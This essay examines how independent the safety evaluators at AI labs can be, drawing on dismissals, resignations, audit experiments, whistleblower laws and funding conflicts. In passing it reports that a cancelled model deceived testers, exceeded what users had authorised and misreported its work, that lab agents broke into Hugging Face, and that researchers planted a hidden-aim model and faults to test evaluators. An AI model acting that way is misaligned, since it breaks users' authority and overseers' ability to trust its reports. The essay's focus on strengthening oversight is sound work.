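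Turning down money is better evidence that norms hold under pressure. In 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers very large pay packages, a few reportedly worth more than $100 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not match individual offers because that would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Employees who turned Meta down and stayed at Anthropic therefore gave up money they could have had at once.

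Even this is hard to interpret now, because Anthropic's value rose so much over the following year that many of those who stayed probably became very rich. An employee who cared only about money might also have stayed if they had foreseen the rise. The policy may have kept people who believed in the mission, people who expected the shares to rise, or both.

Selecting employees for their commitment to safety gets harder as a company grows. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that the company had a safety team before it had a product. It now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

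Anthropic replied that it had tried to show that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to this vision. Its reply and the former employees' account could both be true, since executives can keep their aims while the average recruit becomes less interested in them. Five people's impressions can't establish how much the culture has changed or whether the change has affected any decision about a model.

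Some people outside Anthropic no longer accept that its mission is the right one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Someone who joined Anthropic because she believed in its mission could decide that a launch served it, while a former colleague who shared her fears thought the launch reckless. Both already agree that AI is dangerous, so professional standards would have to help them settle the dispute.

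### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni were safety researchers, and Wang managed programmes for the safety team.

The year before, all three had contributed to a paper that urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable by people. The Wall Street Journal reports that they later raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to avoid such designs and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

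Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He had argued internally that METR needed more access. The executive in charge of research and safety wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

On 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak and suspected Greenblatt. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. About a week later, managers called all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information, and the three deny ever sharing any outside the company.

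The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their firing. Korbak says the company cited how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says it told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says it told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she had reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem.

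Korbak and Balesni believe that OpenAI dismissed them for pressing safety concerns, which the company denies. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its information-handling rules, but did not describe them. It also said that the use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the dismissals.

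Several facts that would help settle the matter are not public. OpenAI hasn't identified the information it says the three mishandled, and nobody has established who, if anyone, leaked the design. Some of the messages may no longer exist. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but someone with something to hide would also use them.

It would be even more useful to know how OpenAI would have treated an employee who had broken the same rules but had not raised awkward safety concerns. The three could have broken a rule that the company enforces strictly only against people it finds troublesome. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Both cases are consistent with OpenAI punishing critics, but also with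 OpenAI being strict about secrets and its safety staff often talking to outsiders.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals probably weakened the norm of speaking openly. Because OpenAI did not name the offence, other employees can't be sure how to avoid committing it, and a cautious employee may avoid outside evaluators altogether. In their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the three wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak up. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss why they dismissed someone, but OpenAI could still tell its remaining staff exactly what they may say to an outside evaluator, as Korbak has asked companies to do.

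The engineers' code of ethics contains the same conflict between confidentiality and public safety, but an engineer can at least cite the code and ask a professional body for advice. Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR, had no such body to ask how much that job allowed him to disclose.

### Leaving a lab in order to object

Robinson resigned voluntarily. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI relied on trial and error, which was no longer adequate for models whose mistakes could be catastrophic. He wanted AI companies to adopt the practices of nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one person's mistake would not be enough to cause a disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his description of these practices as "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

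According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had seen many launches from the inside, so his account deserves more weight than an outsider's. But he also found the culture bad enough to leave, and colleagues who thought the company took enough care had less reason to write an essay about it.

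Nuclear plants did not always have the habits that Robinson admires. Before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators had grown used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that when several unfamiliar problems occurred together, the operators could not form an accurate picture of the reactor. The industry then set up an institute that sends staff from other plants to inspect each one. Nuclear operators developed much of their discipline after a serious accident, under pressure from regulators and from one another. Robinson seems to recognise this, since he also thinks AI companies need stronger outside incentives.

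Josh Engels announced on 12 September that he had left DeepMind three weeks earlier to join METR and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He had enjoyed his work, but thought that AI could cause immense harm within five years and that researchers needed more time, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). Chughtai announced his resignation from DeepMind two days later. He called on companies to slow down, be more open and coordinate their work, and planned to help more people work on preventing a catastrophe.

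They said they left because of the speed of AI development in general, so their departures are not evidence that DeepMind ignored a particular finding. The same is true of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. These cases show that some researchers will act on their beliefs even when doing so hurts them. Engels's move also shows that evaluators can leave the labs and keep doing the same work, which makes it easier for them to refuse to lower their standards.

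Resignations can weaken a lab's norms. If three members of a ten-person team would openly oppose a questionable launch and two of them resign, the third has to object alone.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Wang, objected without resigning by signing an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Signing took some courage, but an evaluator would need much more to recommend delaying a launch. The evaluator would be acting alone, and the delay would hold back only their own employer, whereas the letter asked for measures that would also apply to rival companies. The letter is good evidence that concern about the pace of AI is common among lab staff, but weak evidence of what they would write in a report that could block their lab's launch.

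### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

Three days before the dismissals, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in some ways but fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in telling them what work it had done (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026)). It was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

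OpenAI had strong reasons to launch. It expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, and its annual developer conference was about to begin. It had also paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

The Astra case had a better outcome than the GPT-4o update in 2025, when the testers had only a vague impression to set against good metrics. In 2026, the staff who flagged Astra's behaviour had test results and an agreed standard that the model had failed. The case therefore supports the idea that clear standards help evaluators, but it provides less evidence about a warning based on 3 odd runs in 300.

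The cancellation also doesn't show how well evaluators' norms hold under pressure, because no public account explains who pressed for it or whether anyone resisted. If the executives agreed as soon as they saw the results, the evaluators faced no pressure to back down. The executives also had commercial reasons to agree, because customers soon notice when a model exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for several incidents involving its agents.

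In the same week, a company cancelled a launch on safety grounds and dismissed three members of its safety staff. It cancelled the launch because of a finding that reached managers through internal tests, while the dismissals concerned contact with people outside the company. A lab can take its evaluators' findings seriously and still want to control who else hears about them. Such a lab may catch many faults, but outsiders have to trust it about the faults it decides to accept.

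### What the news leaves out

Dismissals, resignations and cancelled launches are a poor sample of what happens to safety objections. Suppose that evaluators at each of two labs raise 100 serious objections in a year. At the first lab, managers accept 80, the evaluators quietly drop 15, and 5 end in public resignations. At the second, managers accept 10, the evaluators quietly drop 85, and 5 end in public resignations. Newspapers would report five resignations at each lab, even though managers at the first accepted eight times as many objections.

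Successful objections are especially easy to miss. People heard about the cancelled Astra launch partly because they were expecting the model. If an evaluator persuades her managers to fix a fault before anyone outside knows of a launch date, the public sees only a model that works. A researcher who gives in also has no reason to announce it, and she may not remember it as giving in if she gradually persuaded herself that the danger was small.

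Records of ordinary cases would provide better evidence. A lab could count the written objections to its launches and publish how many led to a change. It could also survey its safety staff about undue pressure, as Boeing surveyed its representatives. Such a survey would include people who neither resigned nor appeared in the news.

### Whether competition wears norms down

Without such records, researchers have tried to predict from theory and history what competition will do to safety. Barkett and colleagues are pessimistic. They argue that four processes that preceded the *Challenger* disaster, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes are now at work in frontier labs:

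- pressure to produce, which shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution;
- false assurance from earlier successes, as each harmless release makes the next one look safer;
- divisions within the organisation, which keep warnings from the people who could act on them;
- the erosion of independent oversight, as overseers come to depend on the companies they oversee.

A lab can follow all its safety procedures and still come to accept warning signs as normal, as NASA did in Vaughan's account. Barkett and colleagues add that NASA and Boeing at least began with mature procedures and decades of experience, which AI labs lack. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar processes in all five industries it covered, including healthcare and rail.

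They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Their evidence about AI labs comes largely from public departures, published criticism and the labs' own policies, so it has the same gaps as news coverage. The cancelled launch also counts against the strongest version of their argument, because OpenAI required the model to meet a standard rather than requiring staff to prove that it would cause harm. The standard could still slip from one model to the next, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

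Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about some companies. In this economic model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving customers bad legal advice. A firm's cost per sale is

c = a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of data used for safety training, b/n^β is the extra cost from mistakes that more training could prevent, and a is the remaining cost. β measures how quickly training helps. If β is 0.5, a firm that quadruples its safety data halves the preventable cost.

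With two firms, the first sells a quantity q₁ to each customer and earns a profit of M·q₁², before paying for the extra training:

q₁ = (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γ·c₂)/((2 − γ)(2 + γ))

M is the size of the market, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the firms' services are. The first firm gains when its own cost, c₁, falls and loses when its rival's cost, c₂, falls.

Suppose M is $100 million and γ is 0.8. Each agency has a cost of 0.4, where 1 is the most any customer would pay, and half of this cost comes from preventable mistakes. An agency can spend $2.5 million to quadruple its safety data and reduce its cost to 0.3. The table shows its profit after paying for the training.

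| | Rival doesn't invest | Rival invests |
|---|---|---|
| Agency doesn't invest | $4.59 million | $3.63 million |
| Agency invests | $5.00 million | $3.75 million |

Each agency earns more by investing in safety, whatever its rival does, so both invest and earn $3.75 million each. They would have earned $4.59 million each if neither had invested. Competition makes them spend more on safety than is good for their joint profits, which benefits their customers.

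The provider, by contrast, profits from a safer model only through the fees it negotiates with the agencies. If an improvement is worth $10 million to the agencies and the provider can get half of that in higher fees, it won't spend more than $5 million on it. Tsoy concludes that the provider may invest too little, while the competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. A legal minimum standard would raise safety spending, but a strict one would also reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

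The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a frontier lab is usually the provider. A lab that sells a chatbot directly to the public also resembles a travel agency, so competition may well push it to fix faults that its customers notice. But Tsoy's model covers frequent, relatively minor errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model also concerns company spending to reduce known problems, and a company can spend heavily on those while discouraging staff from looking for new ones.

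## Ways to make safety researchers independent, and what each costs

A lab that pays and manages its evaluators can discourage them from looking for new faults without telling them to stop. Someone outside the lab can change the evaluators' working terms. The best experimental evidence that such changes make people more honest comes from pollution auditors in western India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

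Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, so a strict auditor could expect to lose customers. A proper audit of a typical textile mill cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average, and some auditors probably never took the measurements.

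Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in 2009 and 2010 with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around two cities. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system, and the others got four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
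- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

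Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit, often by a suspiciously small margin. The new system reduced these false readings by 80%, to roughly 6%. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest ones made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore came mainly from the terms of the work, not from choosing different auditors. Studies of judges rarely allow such a clean comparison.

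The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat readings. A higher fee alone wouldn't stop a factory from paying a bribe on top of it. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

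The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own. When it began, auditors under the new system reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution, with no similar jump under the old system. But the researchers introduced the bonus for everyone in the new system at once, so something else that changed that year could explain the jump.

This kind of bonus avoids the usual objection to paying experts by results, because it rewards them for matching a second measurement rather than for giving a particular answer. It works for smoke because a second engineer can measure it in the same chimney. It would also work for AI tests that another team can repeat, but not for the missing log entries.

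The factories also had a reason to care about honest reports, because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. An independent evaluator would have much less effect if nobody had to act on its findings.

### A direct line to the board

An evaluator on a lab's staff can gain some independence by reporting to someone other than the managers who want to launch. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to have an internal team that checks its safety controls, an outside evaluator who does the same, and an independent board committee that hears from both, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The committee must make sure the company fixes the problems that the team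 and the evaluator find.

A direct line to a board committee lets safety researchers bypass managers who might otherwise stop a warning, as managers did before the *Challenger* launch. But directors then have to judge technical findings with little time. If 50 evaluators each send the committee four doubtful results a year, it will have 200 to read. It will need staff to sort them, and those staff could also stop a warning.

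OpenAI already had a committee like this. In September 2024, it gave its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay launches, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later attached conditions to OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission. One condition is that directors may consider only that mission in safety and security decisions, according to *Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that follows the restructuring. This removes a commercial interest from directors' duties, as cash pay would remove one from an evaluator's finances. It is harder to enforce than cash pay, because a director who is thinking about revenue can always give a safety argument for the same vote.

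Direct access to the board doesn't protect an evaluator's post. OpenAI has dissolved its Superalignment and AGI readiness teams and, in 2026, split up its Preparedness team, which assessed the most severe risks (The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). A reorganisation may have good reasons and needn't involve dismissals, but an evaluator who expects one knows that her managers will decide where she goes next. A fixed term would help, but the company would have to keep some weak evaluators until their terms ended.

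### Laws that protect people who report dangers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects lab employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Labs may not punish them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The largest labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors and officers every quarter.

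An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026, and nobody outside the company can say whether it would have done so anyway.

SB 53 covers the job held by the evaluator with the missing log entries, but her evidence may not qualify her for its protection. She would need reasonable cause to believe that her 3 odd runs in 300 pointed to a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law also doesn't protect a report to a newspaper or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

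The European Union's rules are broader in some ways. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects contractors as well as employees, and sometimes people who go public, for example when they have good reason to believe the danger is imminent. But it concerns breaches of the law, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. The directive may also do little to help an evaluator who works in San Francisco.

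Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide, including those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Congress had not passed it by mid-2026, when Anthropic included whistleblower protection in its own outline for a federal law, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

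These laws place only a small burden on labs. Labs have to investigate some mistaken reports, and an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could file a report to make dismissal harder. The more important limitation is that the laws mostly help people who are ready to accuse their employer. They don't help an evaluator who only wants another week of testing, because she has nothing to report.

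### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Outside testers of a lab's models have more freedom to speak than they did in the first experiments. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR warned against saying that it had audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, without enough access for a proper evaluation, and had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found.

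In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding a team of outside evaluators with ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished models themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove narrow kinds of information, and METR can object in public without revealing what it removed.

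METR had already done something similar in its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), which assessed whether Anthropic had good reasons for withholding parts of a report. Readers who can't see those parts at least learn whether an outsider who has seen them thinks the lab is withholding too much.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, the biology nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company until then.

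More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out stricter terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They say labs shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any reward depend on what they find. They also say evaluators should have full editorial control and be able to disclose how much access they had and where they disagreed with one another or with the lab's staff.

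Anthropic's own conditions, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic doesn't apply this rule to its staff. It has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although the two companies announced a large partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. This partnership looks like the kind of commercial tie the open letter would rule out.

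OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners and welcomes the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised, and that OpenAI now measures itself against the weaker terms of the White House accord.

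### The cost of letting outsiders in

Labs worry most about protecting secrets. A model's design is valuable to rivals, and it can also affect how dangerous the model is. Anthropic withholds the design from METR's six embedded evaluators because they may also work with other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The six work separately from other METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic. This protects secrets, but the six can't easily ask their METR colleagues to check their reasoning.

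Outsiders who spend every day in a company may come to see it as the staff do. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, whose record is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to press their concerns. American law bars some senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator. A similar rule for AI evaluators would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but would make the job less attractive to people who might want to work at a lab later.

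Bank supervisors also have regulatory powers, whereas METR's main power is to publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo suggests that evaluators focus on testing the lab's specific safety claims. This makes results harder for the lab to ignore, though the lab still decides which claims to make.

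Labs also choose who examines them. In its 2026 outline for a federal law, Anthropic proposed a system to rate and assign evaluators so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. This is the closest counterpart to random assignment in Gujarat, but it remains a proposal. The White House accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that Congress make embedded evaluators one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests. The authorities could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

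The same plan would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic intends to try a 14-day wait first. A compulsory wait slows the lab even when the model is sound, but it lets an evaluator investigate an oddity without first persuading her managers that it justifies a delay, as she must when she has only a week before a launch. The proposed wait wouldn't help her with an ordinary launch, since it covers only the use of models in AI research.

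### Nonprofits and money from labs

Evaluators can also work outside the AI companies. METR relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, nor any donations that lab employees make or direct. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the labs, which it needs for its research. A lab that disliked METR's findings could still make METR's work more expensive or stop giving it early access.

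Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks labs to pay a fair market price for evaluations. It never lets the fee depend on the result, and it keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

Apollo argues that evaluation should become a normal industry, with a steady income that doesn't depend on donors. Under this arrangement, evaluators aren't paid directly for favourable answers, but a lab that gets an unwelcome answer can hire someone else next time. As Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen faced similar pressure even though its fee didn't officially depend on its opinion. METR's rule removes this pressure, but only a few organisations can find donors willing to replace the money.

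Undisclosed lab money can damage trust in research. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, built a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, but did not disclose the funding publicly until December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. People doubted the results without proof that the money had affected the test, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open.

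### Pay outside the labs

METR needs people who understand how labs train their newest models, and many of them could work for a lab. Barnes, who founded METR, says it has to compete with the labs directly for staff. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months (METR's *Updates*). One estimate puts pay for mid-level technical staff at large labs at about $850,000 a year. If METR spent the whole $71 million on staff, leaving nothing for computing or offices, it could fund about 84 years of one person's work at that rate, or about 237 years at $300,000.

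Official pay scales and advertisements suggest that government institutes are further behind:

| Employer | Salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety research post advertised in January 2026 | $310,000–$460,000 | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, research posts advertised in 2025 | £65,000–£145,000 (about $85,000–$190,000) | No |
| US federal government, top of the general pay scale in 2026 | Just under $200,000 | No |

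The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because London salaries are usually lower than Californian ones, the British government offers a generous pension, and American agencies can sometimes exceed the general pay scale. Even so, the highest salary at the British institute was about 60% of the lowest in OpenAI's advertisement, not counting any shares.

Low pay helps a government institute select for motivation, since someone who turns down a better-paid lab job to work there probably cares about the work, as the able applicants for village health posts in Zambia did. But the institute loses people who care about the work and also have a family to support. It may also train young evaluators who leave for a lab as soon as they are good enough. A government could easily afford to pay a few dozen evaluators much more, but it would have to explain why they earned more than senior officials.

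### Donors with shares in AI companies

An evaluator who leaves a lab can sell her shares, but her new employer may depend on donations from people who have kept theirs. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their equity to charity, and about half the company's staff take part in its donation scheme. Some of these people care a great deal about AI safety, so organisations that evaluate AI are natural places for them to give.

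Suppose a nonprofit spends $20 million a year and gets 40% of it from donors who hold their wealth in lab shares and give in proportion to that wealth. If the shares fall by 30%, the nonprofit loses $2.4 million, enough to employ eight evaluators at $300,000 each. Its staff would have a reason to hope that the labs prosper, even if they owned no lab shares themselves.

The donors' opinions may matter more than the share price. A nonprofit that hopes for a large gift may avoid proposing work that would embarrass the donor's company, even if nobody asks it to. Organisations that want to halt AI development can expect little money from these donors. If more moderate organisations receive a lot, the balance of research and opinion could shift even if nobody changes their mind.

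METR refuses donations from lab employees, which protects it from the most obvious form of this conflict. But former employees and outside investors can also own lab shares, and money can reach METR indirectly. If lab staff give to a foundation that supports many groups, the foundation can spend their money on other groups and send more of its other money to METR. The rule may still be worth having, because no lab employee can threaten to stop giving to METR. However, it means METR gives up what may become the largest source of funding in its field.

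Relying on one donor has risks, even if that donor has few ties to the labs. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists at least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, between March 2025 and October 2026, including a single grant of $22.7 million. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic and have reportedly given that stake to charity. A charity that holds the shares still gains when they rise. Even when shares aren't involved, an organisation with one dominant funder has to worry about that funder's views, much as a lab's evaluator worries about her employer's.

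Nonprofits could publish how much of their income comes from people with large holdings in AI companies, which has little downside. They could also limit that share, but might then hire fewer evaluators. Donors could commit money for several years and give up the right to withdraw it, but this makes it harder to stop funding an organisation that does poor work.

### Governments and universities

Governments can use taxes to pay evaluators, without money from labs or wealthy donors. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and gives money to METR. In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine early versions of their models (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

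An agency's independence does little good without enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline. If five labs each released five models a year and CAISI could finish only ten evaluations in time, 15 models would be released without a completed evaluation. Removing the deadline would ensure that every model was evaluated before release, but it could delay safe models for months.

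The think tank also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Government assessors would be independent of the labs, but not of politicians. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, which reflected a change in political priorities. An official who finds a fault in a model that ministers see as vital to the economy may face the same pressure as a lab employee, but from politicians.

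Tenured university researchers have more secure jobs than anyone at a lab, a nonprofit or an institute, and they can usually publish what they like. But they have less computing power and less access to models. Most can study only models that labs have already released, so their findings come too late to affect the launch. An academic can get more access and computing power by accepting computing credits or a part-time post from a lab, but then has something to lose by criticising that lab.

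### Checking the evaluators

Protection from interference also protects people who do poor work. A tenured professor, a civil servant or a nonprofit with a long grant could run careless tests for years without anyone noticing.

A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat, and read her notes on the rest. This could confirm that she ran the tests she reported, but if the second team also found nothing, it would learn little about how well she had searched.

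Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman (2012) that would go further, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An outside body could do this in AI by training faults into copies of a model and mixing them with ordinary copies. Suppose an evaluator is given ten models, each with a planted fault that appears in one run in a hundred. An evaluator who does 300 runs on each model has about a 99% chance of finding at least eight of the faults, while one who does 50 has about a 1% chance. It might take decades of ordinary releases to distinguish the two evaluators as clearly.

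Researchers at Anthropic tried a version of this in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. Planted faults can therefore also show how much a lab's restrictions on access reduce an evaluator's chances of finding a problem.

Testing evaluators with planted faults takes a lot of work, because somebody has to build convincing faults and keep them secret. It also tests only for faults the designers thought of. Evaluators who knew their reputation depended on finding planted faults would learn what such faults usually look like, and might spend less time on anything that didn't resemble them.
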